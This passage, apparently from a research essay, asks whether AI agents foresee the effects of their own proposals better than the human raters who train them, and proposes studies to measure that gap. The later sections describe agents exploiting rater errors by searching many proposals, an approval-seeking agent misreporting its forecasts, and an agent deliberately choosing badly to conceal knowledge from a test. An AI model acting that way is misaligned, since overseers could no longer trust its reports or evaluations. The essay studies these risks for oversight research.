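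The interviews revealed sources of error but couldn't measure how much each contributed. Lundberg and colleagues expect most predictions of this kind to remain inaccurate, though they call this speculation.

### Which posts will spread

Data on social media are far more plentiful. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would share a post on Twitter. Their models used information about the post, the person who wrote it and the past success of both. The best model explained less than half of the variation in shares, up from about a third in an earlier study.

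In that earlier study, averages were also much easier to predict than single cases. For groups of posts with similar predictions, the average prediction matched the average outcome almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but the R² for individual posts was only 0.34. A forecaster can therefore be right about which kinds of post tend to spread and still be wrong about most individual posts.

Martin and colleagues then simulated how posts spread through a network like Twitter. In the simulation they could know everything in advance. Much better predictions were possible if the forecaster knew each post's exact quality and all the posts were similar in quality. Small errors in judging quality, or slight differences between posts, substantially lowered the limit on accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit is probably not far from what their best model achieved.

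Forecasts of a post's spread become much more accurate once it has begun to spread, because early success tends to bring more success. A rater judging a new bus fare could likewise use a month of ticket counts, but not if they have to score the proposal before anyone has tried it.

### Forecasts over decades

Few people have recorded long-range forecasts and waited to score them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores the probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

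Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster at longer range on topics where expertise hadn't helped with shorter forecasts. An agent that understood weapons programmes better could therefore plausibly keep an advantage for many years, while one that studied borders might have none.

This is weak evidence about how much forecasting error no one can remove. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change, which makes long forecasts easier. The events were also not independent, since the break-up of one country can create many new borders. All the forecasters were people, so a better forecaster could still have done much better than the specialists.

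### Forecasts of AI progress

Even good forecasters have recently made large errors about AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public had the largest errors. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

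Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters could have done better, because irreducible error alone should make forecasts too high about as often as too low. But progress in one area of AI often comes with progress in others, so a single unpredictable advance could make many forecasts too low.

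The differences between groups are better evidence. If the superforecasters had forecast as accurately as the public facts allowed, AI experts with the same facts could have beaten them only by luck. Luck may still explain part of the gap, since anyone who always expects rapid progress will forecast well when progress happens to be rapid. Company leaders may also have known about unreleased models. Even so, some of the superforecasters' error was probably avoidable.

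This counts against a general claim that trained forecasters are already close to the limit, though the claim may still hold for elections.

### What a failed prediction can't show

Even the best forecaster's error may be partly avoidable, so it sets only an upper limit on the irreducible error. With an R² of 0.19 for grades, at most about 81% of the variation is irreducible given the survey data. The result is consistent with a true figure of 80% or 40%. Having 160 teams fail instead of one makes little difference, because they may all have lacked the same idea.

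A success is more informative, because if one forecaster reliably beats another using the same facts, the loser's avoidable error must be at least as large as the gap between their errors. Zhang and colleagues report that five-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990, so the 1990 error was far from a natural limit.

Theoretical limits can be wrong too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that learning to forecast the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, which neural networks don't do.

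Researchers need either a trustworthy model of the system or many repetitions of the same situation to show that error is irreducible. Weather forecasters have reasonably good models. Martin and colleagues had something close to repetitions, because their data included the past performance of identical content. Most of the variation was still unexplained, though differences in timing and audience could account for some of it.

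| Subject | How far ahead | Best result | What is known about the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day-to-day weather outside the tropics | Days | Useful for about 10 days in the 2019 study | About two weeks in physics-based models, possibly longer for the largest patterns |
| Weather patterns under 200 km | Hours to days | Not measured separately | Less than 3 days in the same models |
| Tropical cyclones | 3 days | As accurate as earlier 2-day forecasts | Not reached, since forecasts are still improving |
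| School grades | 6 years | R² of 0.19 | At most 81% of the variation is irreducible, given the survey data |
| Sharing of a Twitter post | Before anyone shares it | R² below 0.5 | Probably not far above this, according to simulations |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Up to 25 years | Specialists beat generalists | Unknown |
| AI progress | About 18 months | AI experts beat superforecasters, though most people guessed too low | Unknown, but superforecasters were probably not at it |

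The effect of the flat bus fare on ridership is easier to predict than one child's grades, because ridership averages over many people. But cities don't get published daily forecasts of a fare's effects, as they do of the weather, and few other cities have tried the same scheme. Nobody has measured how much of the official's error is avoidable here. If an adviser using the same records reliably beat the official on many such schemes, that would show that at least some of the error was avoidable.

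## From forecasting events to foreseeing the effects of one's own actions

People and bots in a forecasting tournament have no influence over the events they predict, whereas an AI adviser in training has to predict the effects of its own proposal. The adviser also knows more than its rater about what it will do next, and it chose the proposal from many others. Its predictive advantage over the rater may therefore be larger or smaller than tournament scores suggest.

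### Predicting an effect

Suppose councils mostly adopt flat bus fares when developers are building new housing along the routes. In cities that adopt them, ridership rises 12% in the next year, but it would have risen 8% anyway. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern can predict the 12% accurately and do well in a tournament without knowing how much of the rise the fare causes. An official deciding whether to adopt the fare needs to know that it adds 4 percentage points.

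Betting markets have the same difficulty. People can bet on what ridership will be if the city adopts the fare, but Alexander points out that nobody can write settlement rules for such a bet that express the causal question. People can ask an AI that question directly, but they have no sure way to grade its answer.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance, so any difference between the groups' results comes from the treatment or from noise. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested language models on two such trials, whose interventions raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Models trained on a pilot of the trial reproduced each group's vaccination rate but not how the interventions changed behaviour. An effect is often a small difference between two large numbers, so small errors in those numbers matter more when predicting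 the effect. If the true rates are 70% and 74%, a model that is off by up to two points on each could predict an effect of anything from zero to eight points.

Models have done better on survey experiments, in which people read something and then answer questions. Researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 such experiments, which measured 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that appeared after the model's training data ended. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but the predicted effects were systematically too large.

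In other settings the predicted effects are too small. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used an archive of tests from the website Upworthy and found that raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Adjusting the outputs to match human results eliminated the shortfall, so a rater with good records of past experiments could correct this kind of error too.

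A rater may only need to know the direction of an effect. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that a model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics papers with 78% accuracy. The model performed poorly on experiments about complex social issues such as ethnicity and social norms. Because the papers were well known, some of the results may also have been in its training data.

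### Models against experts

Several studies have asked models and specialists to predict the same research results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) asked 171 neuroscientists and 15 language models to tell a real recent abstract from a copy with changed findings. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two AI research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They compared 25 specialists, who voted in groups of five, with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and given a tool for finding papers.

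*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and experts in each subfield on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 experts at predicting the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions.

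*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), the study closest to the bus fare example, evaluated predictions of which of two versions of a web page would win a real test with customers. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, but most of the results are unflattering to its product. The study scores predictions with kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the new version won 76% of the tests, so always choosing it would score 76%.

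| Study | What the forecasters predicted | AI | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Which of two abstracts is real | 81.4% correct | 63.4% correct |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two research ideas works better | 64.4% correct | 48.9% correct |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Results of natural-science experiments | 14–26% correct | About 20% correct |
| Lippert and colleagues | Sizes of effects in one behavioural study | Correlation of 0.89 | Correlation of 0.87 |
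| Dooskin | Which of two web pages wins | Kappa of 0.14 | Kappa of about 0 |

The neuroscience result is the clearest case of AI outperforming people. Even among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, only 66.2% were correct. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the findings, so they must also have used the background and methods. But choosing between two written results is easier than predicting one without being given options, as an adviser must.

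The lead on AI research is less certain. Only 45 pairs had human answers. The system got 29 right and the humans 22, and luck could easily explain much of that gap. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the human score rose to 60%. Their system got 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but there is no human score on that set for comparison.

On web pages, the model was barely better than guessing. When Dooskin kept only the tests with statistically significant results, the model's kappa fell to 0.11, with an interval that included zero. The 15 experts agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but not with the customers. If a rater and an agent have learned the same folk wisdom about what customers like, neither will have much advantage in foresight.

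Luo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. How hard a neuroscience question was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for models (0.15), while different models mostly struggled with the same questions (0.75). In neuroscience, a person could therefore add more to a model's forecast than a second model could.

### More capability or more records

In the study by Lippert and colleagues, the correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.07 with GPT-3.5 to 0.89 with GPT-4, which matched the experts and left little room for improvement. In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reached 53.7% after the same training that took GPT-4.1 to 77%. Part of that difference is probably due to missing facts rather than less skill, because GPT-3.5's knowledge ended in 2021.

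Other comparisons show little benefit from a bigger model. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones on the neuroscience abstracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on 159 web-page tests. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that specially trained small models match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas.

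Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on capability. Vivalt gave six models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models could not search the web, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. In one case, the models predicted how different pricing rules in an online shop would change the chance that a visitor bought something. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome and scored the models by their average squared error.

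Part of that error is irreducible noise in the studies. The second column below shows the error after subtracting an estimate of this noise, for the questions where Vivalt could calculate it.

| Forecaster | Squared error, 862 questions | Squared error without noise, 538 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
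| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

In the second column, GPT-5.1's error was 36% lower than the error from always predicting no effect, and GPT-6 Astra's was 62% lower. Almost all of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the next models, and the other five models are too close to rank with confidence. More capable models seem to predict effects better, but Vivalt had no human comparison group, so the study can't show whether agents' lead over raters grows. Its questions may also be unusually easy, since Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans.

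Access to past results can matter more than the choice of model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to rank proposed changes to the training of a small language model by how much each would help. They scored the rankings by correlation with the actual order. The best model scored 0.62 without records of earlier experiments. When the models had these records, the worst scored 0.64 and the best scored 0.90. Making one model reason as long as possible raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised it to 0.89.

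Even a simple statistical method, which predicts that a change will do about as well as the most similar past changes, scored 0.78 with the records, higher than any model scored without them. If the bus adviser's advantage comes from having read the results of other fare schemes, an official with those results and a much weaker assistant could predict better than an adviser without them.

The simple method works less well when its records come from other systems. Across five settings, it averaged only 0.36 with such records, compared with 0.63 for a language model with no records. In one case, the simple method predicted that a variant of a training method called Muon would help, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse, which the language model had predicted almost exactly. An official who relies on other cities'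 results could make the same mistake if, for example, their own city already has low fares. A more capable adviser would have an advantage in such cases.

Plans may also become more convincing faster than they become more accurate. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to propose methods for reaching scientific results that researchers later achieved. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, but the score for matching the method that worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A rater who takes detail as a sign of accuracy will therefore be more easily misled by the newer model. GPT-5.4 did pick the right method from a list 79% of the time, up from 53% for GPT-4o. But all six models scored between 45% and 53% when predicting whether an advance would happen by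 a given date, which is no better than chance.

### Knowing when a forecast is wrong

A forecast is more useful to a rater if the agent can tell how reliable it is. In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, the models couldn't tell. They were right about 20% of the time whether or not they called a result predictable. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models also did better on the questions the experts had called predictable. A rater with the right expertise may therefore know better than the agent when to trust the agent's forecast.

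Vivalt's results are more favourable to AI. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges did so only 65.3% of the time, a clear sign of overconfidence, but the five newer models' ranges did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. The models also tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger, as they should.

These findings suggest that self-knowledge improves with capability for familiar kinds of numerical forecasts, but they don't show that it improves in general. How researchers measure confidence also seems to matter. Luo and colleagues measured how much more surprising one abstract was to the model than the other, instead of asking the model how sure it was. By that measure, the 2024 models were more often right when they were more confident.

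A model's consistency when asked the same question repeatedly is a poor guide to whether its prediction is right. Dooskin had a model judge each pair of web pages many times. On a fresh set of tests, its votes were unanimous in 33 cases. The model had judged 31 of these in an earlier run and gave the same answer every time, yet it did slightly worse than chance.

### Knowing what comes next

None of these experiments tested how well a model predicts its own later actions, where an agent might seem to have an unbeatable advantage. Suppose the flat fare has a 0.3 chance of success by itself and a 0.7 chance if the adviser adds buses wherever crowding appears. The adviser intends to add them and forecasts 0.7. The official doesn't know whether the adviser will add them and forecasts 0.5. If the adviser does as it intends, the official's avoidable error is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 and the adviser's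 is zero.

But suppose advisers of this kind follow through only half the time. The true chance of success is then 0.5, and the adviser is the one with an avoidable error of 0.04. An official who has watched earlier schemes could know how often advisers follow through when the adviser doesn't. Models do fail to act on their own beliefs, as when they understocked in the simulated wholesale business.

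A more capable agent will probably carry out its plans more reliably, so it would predict its own behaviour more accurately even if it understood itself no better. An official who asks for the plan should also check whether the adviser has kept to earlier ones, though an adviser that has kept to small plans may not keep to a large one.

### Picking the highest score

An agent can also submit overrated proposals without foreseeing anything, because it tries many and keeps the one the rater likes best. Suppose each proposal's true value is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The official's error is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the score is the sum of the two. The official isn't biased, because the errors average out to zero over all proposals. The adviser submits the proposal with the highest score.

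A high score is partly merit and partly luck. Because value and error vary equally here, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a proposal that scores 3 is on average worth 1.5. Let m be the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores are √2 times as spread out, so the highest of n scores averages √2 × m, and the expected overrating is half of that:

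m/√2

| Proposals tried | Average score of the winner | Average true value | Average overrating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

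In this example the official is disappointed but not harmed. As the number of proposals n grows, the winner's true value rises as fast as the overrating, and the chance that the winner is worse than an average proposal is 1 in n + 1, or about 0.1% with a thousand proposals. Considering more proposals is therefore a good idea when the errors are like those in this example.

When a few of an official's errors are very large, an adviser that searches through more proposals can do more harm, even if it foresees consequences no better than the official does. Suppose the official judges ordinary proposals perfectly, but one proposal in 500 has a hidden flaw that makes it look worth 6 when it is really worth −6. Each adviser submits the proposal that the official would rate highest. An adviser that tries ten proposals has a 2% chance of finding a flawed one, and its submissions are worth 1.4 on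 average. An adviser that tries a thousand has an 86% chance. Ordinary proposals almost never score as high as 6, so it submits a flawed one whenever it finds one, and its submissions are worth about −4.8 on average. Neither adviser knows that the flaw exists, so neither has a foresight advantage over the official.

An agent that does recognise the flaw can produce such a proposal on the first try. The training method MONA does not prevent either problem, because each requires only one proposal.

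Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates according to how unreliable they are. Discounting every score by half would correct the official's expectations but leave the same proposal in first place, so training would reward it just as before. The order changes only if the official discounts unfamiliar proposals more. Suppose an extra bus lane scores 2 and the official's errors about bus lanes have a standard deviation of 0.5. Crowding-based pricing scores 4, but with a standard deviation of 2. The proper discounts leave 80% of the first score and 20% of the second, so the bus lane ranks first, with 1.6 against 0.8. Discounting this way reduces the optimiser's curse, but the official will also turn down some unfamiliar schemes that would have worked.

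Improving the rater helps more. If the standard deviation of the official's errors in the first example falls from 1 to 0.5, the expected overrating with a thousand proposals is 0.7, less than the 1.1 expected with ten proposals before the improvement. So an assistant that halves the official's errors more than makes up for a hundredfold increase in proposals, as long as it doesn't leave a few very large errors behind.

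### What tournament parity leaves out

An AI adviser that matches human forecasters in tournaments is probably worse at predicting the effects of a new action than its tournament results suggest. The best bots draw on news and market prices, which don't exist for a fare that no city has tried. The model barely beat guessing when it predicted the results of web page experiments, which are among the most common experiments in business.

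That doesn't mean the rater is safer, because the experts couldn't predict the winning page at all. When both sides know very little, the gap between them is small however weak the rater is. The gap can be much larger in subjects such as neuroscience, where the literature is too large for anyone to read. Models were 18 points ahead of neuroscience specialists at a time when the best human forecasters still beat AI in tournaments. So tournament scores can overstate or understate how much more an agent can foresee than its rater, depending on how much there is to read and who has read it.

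An agent in training chooses which proposal the rater sees, whereas a bot in a forecasting tournament answers the questions it is given. Because of this choice, the rater's errors about the harm that follows are mostly underestimates. If the agent tries a thousand proposals and submits the one that scores best, the rater is most likely to be wrong about that one, even if the agent and the rater forecast equally well on average.

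## Tests that could settle the question

All four positions in this dispute allow that AI can forecast better than a person rating alone, and that this lead may grow for a while. They differ about what happens to that lead when the horizon is long, when the rater has read the agent's argument, and when the rater has AI help. In the table, "gap" means the agent's foresight advantage.

| Position | As agents become more capable | As the horizon lengthens | After the rater reads the agent's argument | With an equally capable assistant |
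| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger agents foresee what raters cannot | Gap keeps growing, especially on the agents' own proposals | Gap grows until effects become unpredictable | Gap closes only for effects the agent mentions | Gap still grows |
| Unpredictability limits everyone | Gap levels off | Gap rises, peaks and shrinks towards zero | Little change at long horizons | Little change at long horizons |
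| Checking is easier than predicting | Gap may grow until the rater sees the argument | Gap stays small if the rater can check each step today | Gap becomes small and stays small | Assistant finds some of the effects the agent left out |
| Raters with AI help keep up | Gap over unaided raters may grow | Gap over assisted raters doesn't grow at any horizon | Some improvement, even without an assistant | Gap stays level or shrinks |

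A rising score on a forecasting benchmark is compatible with every position. To tell the positions apart, a study has to include raters and vary the help they get.

### A study, step by step

The study needs a setting where someone can carry out hundreds of proposals and record the results. Few cities would try hundreds of bus fares, but online shops test changes constantly, and researchers can try any scheme in a simulated city.

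Models from several generations propose actions for the same setting. The researchers choose a fixed set of these proposals and have everyone forecast their consequences. They also keep the proposals each model would submit itself. Comparing the two sets shows whether any growth in the models' advantage comes from better forecasting or from proposals that are harder for raters to understand.

Everyone then forecasts the same consequences before anyone carries out the actions. For the flat fare, they might give the probability that ridership will have risen by 10% after a month, a year and five years. The researchers assign raters at random to work alone, to read the agent's argument, or to use an assistant built on the same model as the agent. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI well may be better forecasters anyway, as in Ming's pilot. The assistant should also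 forecast by itself, to show whether the person improves on its forecasts.

Next, the researchers carry out a random sample of the proposals, including some that the raters disliked. If they carried out only the popular ones, they would never find out which good proposals the raters had rejected. They should also carry out each model's highest-rated proposal, because training would reward that one and the rater is most likely to have overrated it.

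As the results come in, the researchers compare the agents' errors with each group's errors at each horizon. The raters then score the same proposals again after seeing the outcomes, as the shoppers did in the study by Liang and colleagues. If the two sets of scores rank the proposals in nearly the same order, the gap does little harm to training, however large it is.

### Designs to build on

The closest existing design comes from machine learning, where an experiment can finish within hours. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and make 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score.

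The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, and the worst, Kimi K3, had 0.13. R² here measures how closely the predictions follow the results, even if the predicted changes are the wrong size. All five models underestimated large changes. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3. Relying on a rater no better than Kimi K3 would therefore miss much of the gain from using Opus 5.5 to choose from the same list.

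The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, but that doesn't show whether their predictions about their own ideas were more accurate. The experiment also had no human raters, but researchers could add some without changing much else.

Researchers study supervision with a related method called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model on a task they couldn't do well alone, and experts then grade the result. In a study of foresight, the recorded outcome could replace most of the experts' grading. Experts could still judge whether a rater had noticed a side effect that nobody measured.

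Researchers can replay a simulated world many times from the same point, which they can't do in any real setting. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models written reports on simulated worlds, including cities from an open-source version of the game SimCity. They replayed each world 1,000 times from the moment of the report, with different random events. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true probability, so they could calculate each forecast's avoidable error directly. If the true probability is 0.3, 1,000 replays will usually estimate it to within 0.03.

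In the simulated cities, more capable models had smaller avoidable errors on questions that were neither very likely nor very unlikely (a rank correlation of 0.80). In the strategy game FreeCiv, the correlation was only 0.18, and the best model's avoidable error was 0.103, compared with 0.074 from using the average from other games. The models hadn't seen those other games, so a rater with the records could have beaten every model. Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, which may have hidden some of the stronger models' ability.

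When models forecast statistics about the simulated cities, their average avoidable error rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten, on a scale that adjusts for the size of each quantity. More avoidable error leaves more room for one forecaster to beat another, so ten game years is apparently still short of the point where, according to Barak and Edelman, sophisticated forecasters can do no better than a rule of thumb.

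These experiments can't measure the gap because they didn't compare the models with raters. In an earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked ten people to answer 24 questions about two game worlds. The group's average forecast was about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, though we can't conclude much about people in general from such a small pilot. Repeating the pilot with more people, some of them assisted, is probably the cheapest way to begin the full study.

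### Turning up the noise

Barak and Edelman ask for research on how noise affects reinforcement learning, especially whether it changes the value of larger models. Some studies vary either noise or model size, but there seems to be no published study that varies both.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests agents at five levels of random noise in the reward, the highest a hundred times the lowest. But an agent can average out noisy rewards over many trials, so the noise slows learning without making the world less predictable.

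In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied model size and measured performance by the least computing power needed to reach a given score with a model of any size. Performance on this measure grew smoothly with model size. But it could keep growing even if the score had almost stopped rising, and Barak and Edelman's prediction is about the score. In a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits, a longer horizon shifted the relation between computing power and the best model size but barely changed how fast the best size grew with computing power.

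A result from one game may not carry over to another. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested scaling laws at ten to a hundred times the computing power used to fit them, and argues that no such law holds for every environment.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulated city by making random events more frequent and testing models of several sizes at each frequency. They would have to decide what kind of noise to add, because pure noise doesn't change the gap between the agent's squared error and the rater's. Suppose the predictable part of the change in ridership has a variance of 1, and the agent can explain 80% of it and the rater 50%. Adding pure noise with variance N gives the agent a squared error of 0.2 + N and the rater 0.5 + N, so the gap is 0.3 for any N.

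As a share of all the variation, however, the same gap is 0.3 without noise, 0.15 when N is 1, and 0.075 when N is 3. A researcher who reports only R² might conclude that noise had destroyed the agent's advantage, even though its lead in predicting passenger numbers is unchanged. Barak and Edelman's argument is about noise that compounds, as in the pinball game. That kind of noise does destroy the advantage, because it destroys the predictable part itself.

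### What gets in the way

The most obvious obstacle is the time these tests take. Five-year forecasts recorded today would eventually show whether AI's advantage grew from one model to the next, but by then the models would be old, and the results would come too late to help anyone who had to decide in the meantime.

Measuring early signs or simulating participants gives faster results, but those results can be misleading. Persson discusses how the difficulties compound when a model's responses replace people's and the outcome lies far in the future. Such a study relies on the model responding as people would and on early responses predicting later ones.

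Testing models on past events avoids waiting for outcomes, but the models may have already seen the answers. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions about planned economics studies. Most didn't match a unique published result, and only 1,459 passed all the checks. To include GPT-6 Astra, Vivalt could use only papers released since May 2026, which left 862 questions. The newest model, the one people most want to know about, therefore had the fewest questions. Newly generated simulated worlds avoid the risk of leaked answers because no model can have read about them.

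Recorded outcomes can also be unreliable. Dooskin rechecked 336 web-page tests with a declared winner and found that 44% of the winners came from results that weren't statistically significant. The model agreed with those winners more than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suspects that the model had picked up the same folk wisdom as the people who recorded the winners. Grading forecasts against such records could count a shared prejudice as foresight, so a study should use the measured effects and their uncertainty instead of a list of winners.

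Researchers also can't observe what would have happened without an action. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI models about five rule changes at a fact-checking service on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers used a statistical model of earlier activity to estimate what would have happened without each change. The AI models had to predict whether activity would be above, below or within 20% of that estimate, over the first two weeks and again over days 29 to 90. If the estimate is wrong, an accurate forecast can be marked as incorrect.

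Random assignment is better where it is possible. A city could introduce the flat fare on randomly chosen routes, though passengers may switch between routes and blur the comparison. In a simulation, researchers can run the same world with and without the action. Lee and colleagues did this with vaccination in a simulated epidemic. The correlation between a model's capability and its accuracy in forecasting new infections was 0.70 when 25% of people received the vaccine, but only 0.25 when 90% did. At 90%, the outbreak probably had so little room to grow that even weak models could forecast it fairly well. So how much capability helps can depend heavily on which action the agent proposes.

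The hardest obstacle is that an agent may not report what it expects. An agent that seeks approval has an incentive to forecast success, and the resulting errors would lead a test to underestimate its foresight. Researchers can ask a separate copy for the forecast, reward that copy only for accuracy, and tell it that no rater will see the answer.

Researchers can also compare an agent's forecasts with its choices. The agent picks one of ten proposals and is rewarded based on the actual result. If its picks reliably turn out better than the proposals its forecasts favoured, its choices drew on information missing from those forecasts. An agent that recognises the test could still conceal this by choosing badly, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the forecasts left nothing out.

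### How many questions it would take

The latest comparison between bots and professional forecasters shows how much data such a study needs. The professionals led by 0.26 points in summer 2026, and Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for that lead. This means the lead was about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error is about 3.2 points.

Suppose the true gap is 2 points, meaning that one side gives the actual outcome about 2% more probability than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the gap must equal 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The standard error must therefore fall to

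2 / 2.8 = 0.71 points

It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the tournament would need

(3.2 / 0.71)² ≈ 20

times as many. If the summer had about as many questions as the 99 in spring, that means some 2,000 questions, or nearly seven years of tournaments at three a year. Results varied less in spring, when the standard error was about 1.8 points. At that level, about seven times as many questions would be enough.

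The 2-point figure should be based on how large a gap would matter, not on the gap found in a small pilot. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* notes that researchers have long known that pilot estimates of effects are too noisy even for planning a larger trial.

Detecting a large advantage takes far less data than detecting whether it is growing. In the original bus example, about 41 independent schemes would give an 80% chance of detecting the adviser's advantage of 0.08. Detecting that a perfect adviser's advantage is 0.01 larger would take about 660 schemes, even if both advisers forecast the same ones.

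Replaying a simulated world removes most of the luck in each outcome, so a simulation needs far fewer schemes. Researchers would still need a variety of worlds, because they would learn little about other cities from replaying one city a thousand times.

Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Vivalt's 862 questions came from only 21 papers, about 41 per paper. If errors on questions from the same paper had a correlation of 0.2, the 862 questions would provide about as much evidence as 96 independent ones. Fan and colleagues' 40 questions all came from five rule changes.

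A study must also be able to show that a gap has stopped growing, and failing to detect growth is not enough to show this. Before comparing two models, Dooskin set a limit of 0.20 in kappa, below which a difference would count as equivalence. The difference was 0.04, with an interval well within that limit. Setting a limit in advance is good practice, but this one was too generous because the cheaper model's score was only 0.21. A limit of 0.20 would be useless for the bus advisers, where the increase in question is 0.01.

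### Results that would refute each position

The claim that stronger agents increasingly foresee consequences that raters cannot would fail if the agents' advantage in prediction over assisted raters stayed level or shrank over several generations of models. This would have to hold for the agents' own proposals as well as the fixed set, and for consequences years away as well as weeks away. The agents' choices would also have to show no sign of knowledge that their forecasts left out.

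The claim would be doubtful if each new generation of models kept increasing its lead over raters at long horizons, where Barak and Edelman expect the lead to disappear. The lead would have to grow for actions whose effects depend on many people's choices. A few successes with contracts or computer programs wouldn't refute the claim, because the effects of contracts and programs can be predictable for decades. A lead that levels off would support the claim only if models kept improving at shorter horizons. Otherwise, they might have stopped getting better at forecasting.

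If checking is easier than predicting, raters who have read an agent's argument should forecast almost as well as the agent. The position would fail if these raters fell further behind with each generation of agents, even when they had time to check every step. It would also fail if they forecast the stated effects accurately but kept approving proposals with bad effects that the agents had foreseen and left out of their arguments.

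The claim that AI help lets raters keep up would fail if their assistants improved as fast as the agents and the gap between agent and rater grew anyway. The assistant's forecasts would help explain why. If the assistant forecasts as well as the agent but the rater doesn't, the rater is making poor use of good advice, and the developer could let the assistant supply the forecast. If the assistant forecasts worse than the agent despite being a copy of it with the same records and tools, the agent has knowledge that its copy isn't reporting. This result would count against Christiano's version of the argument, in which the assistant learns whatever the agent learns about distant effects.
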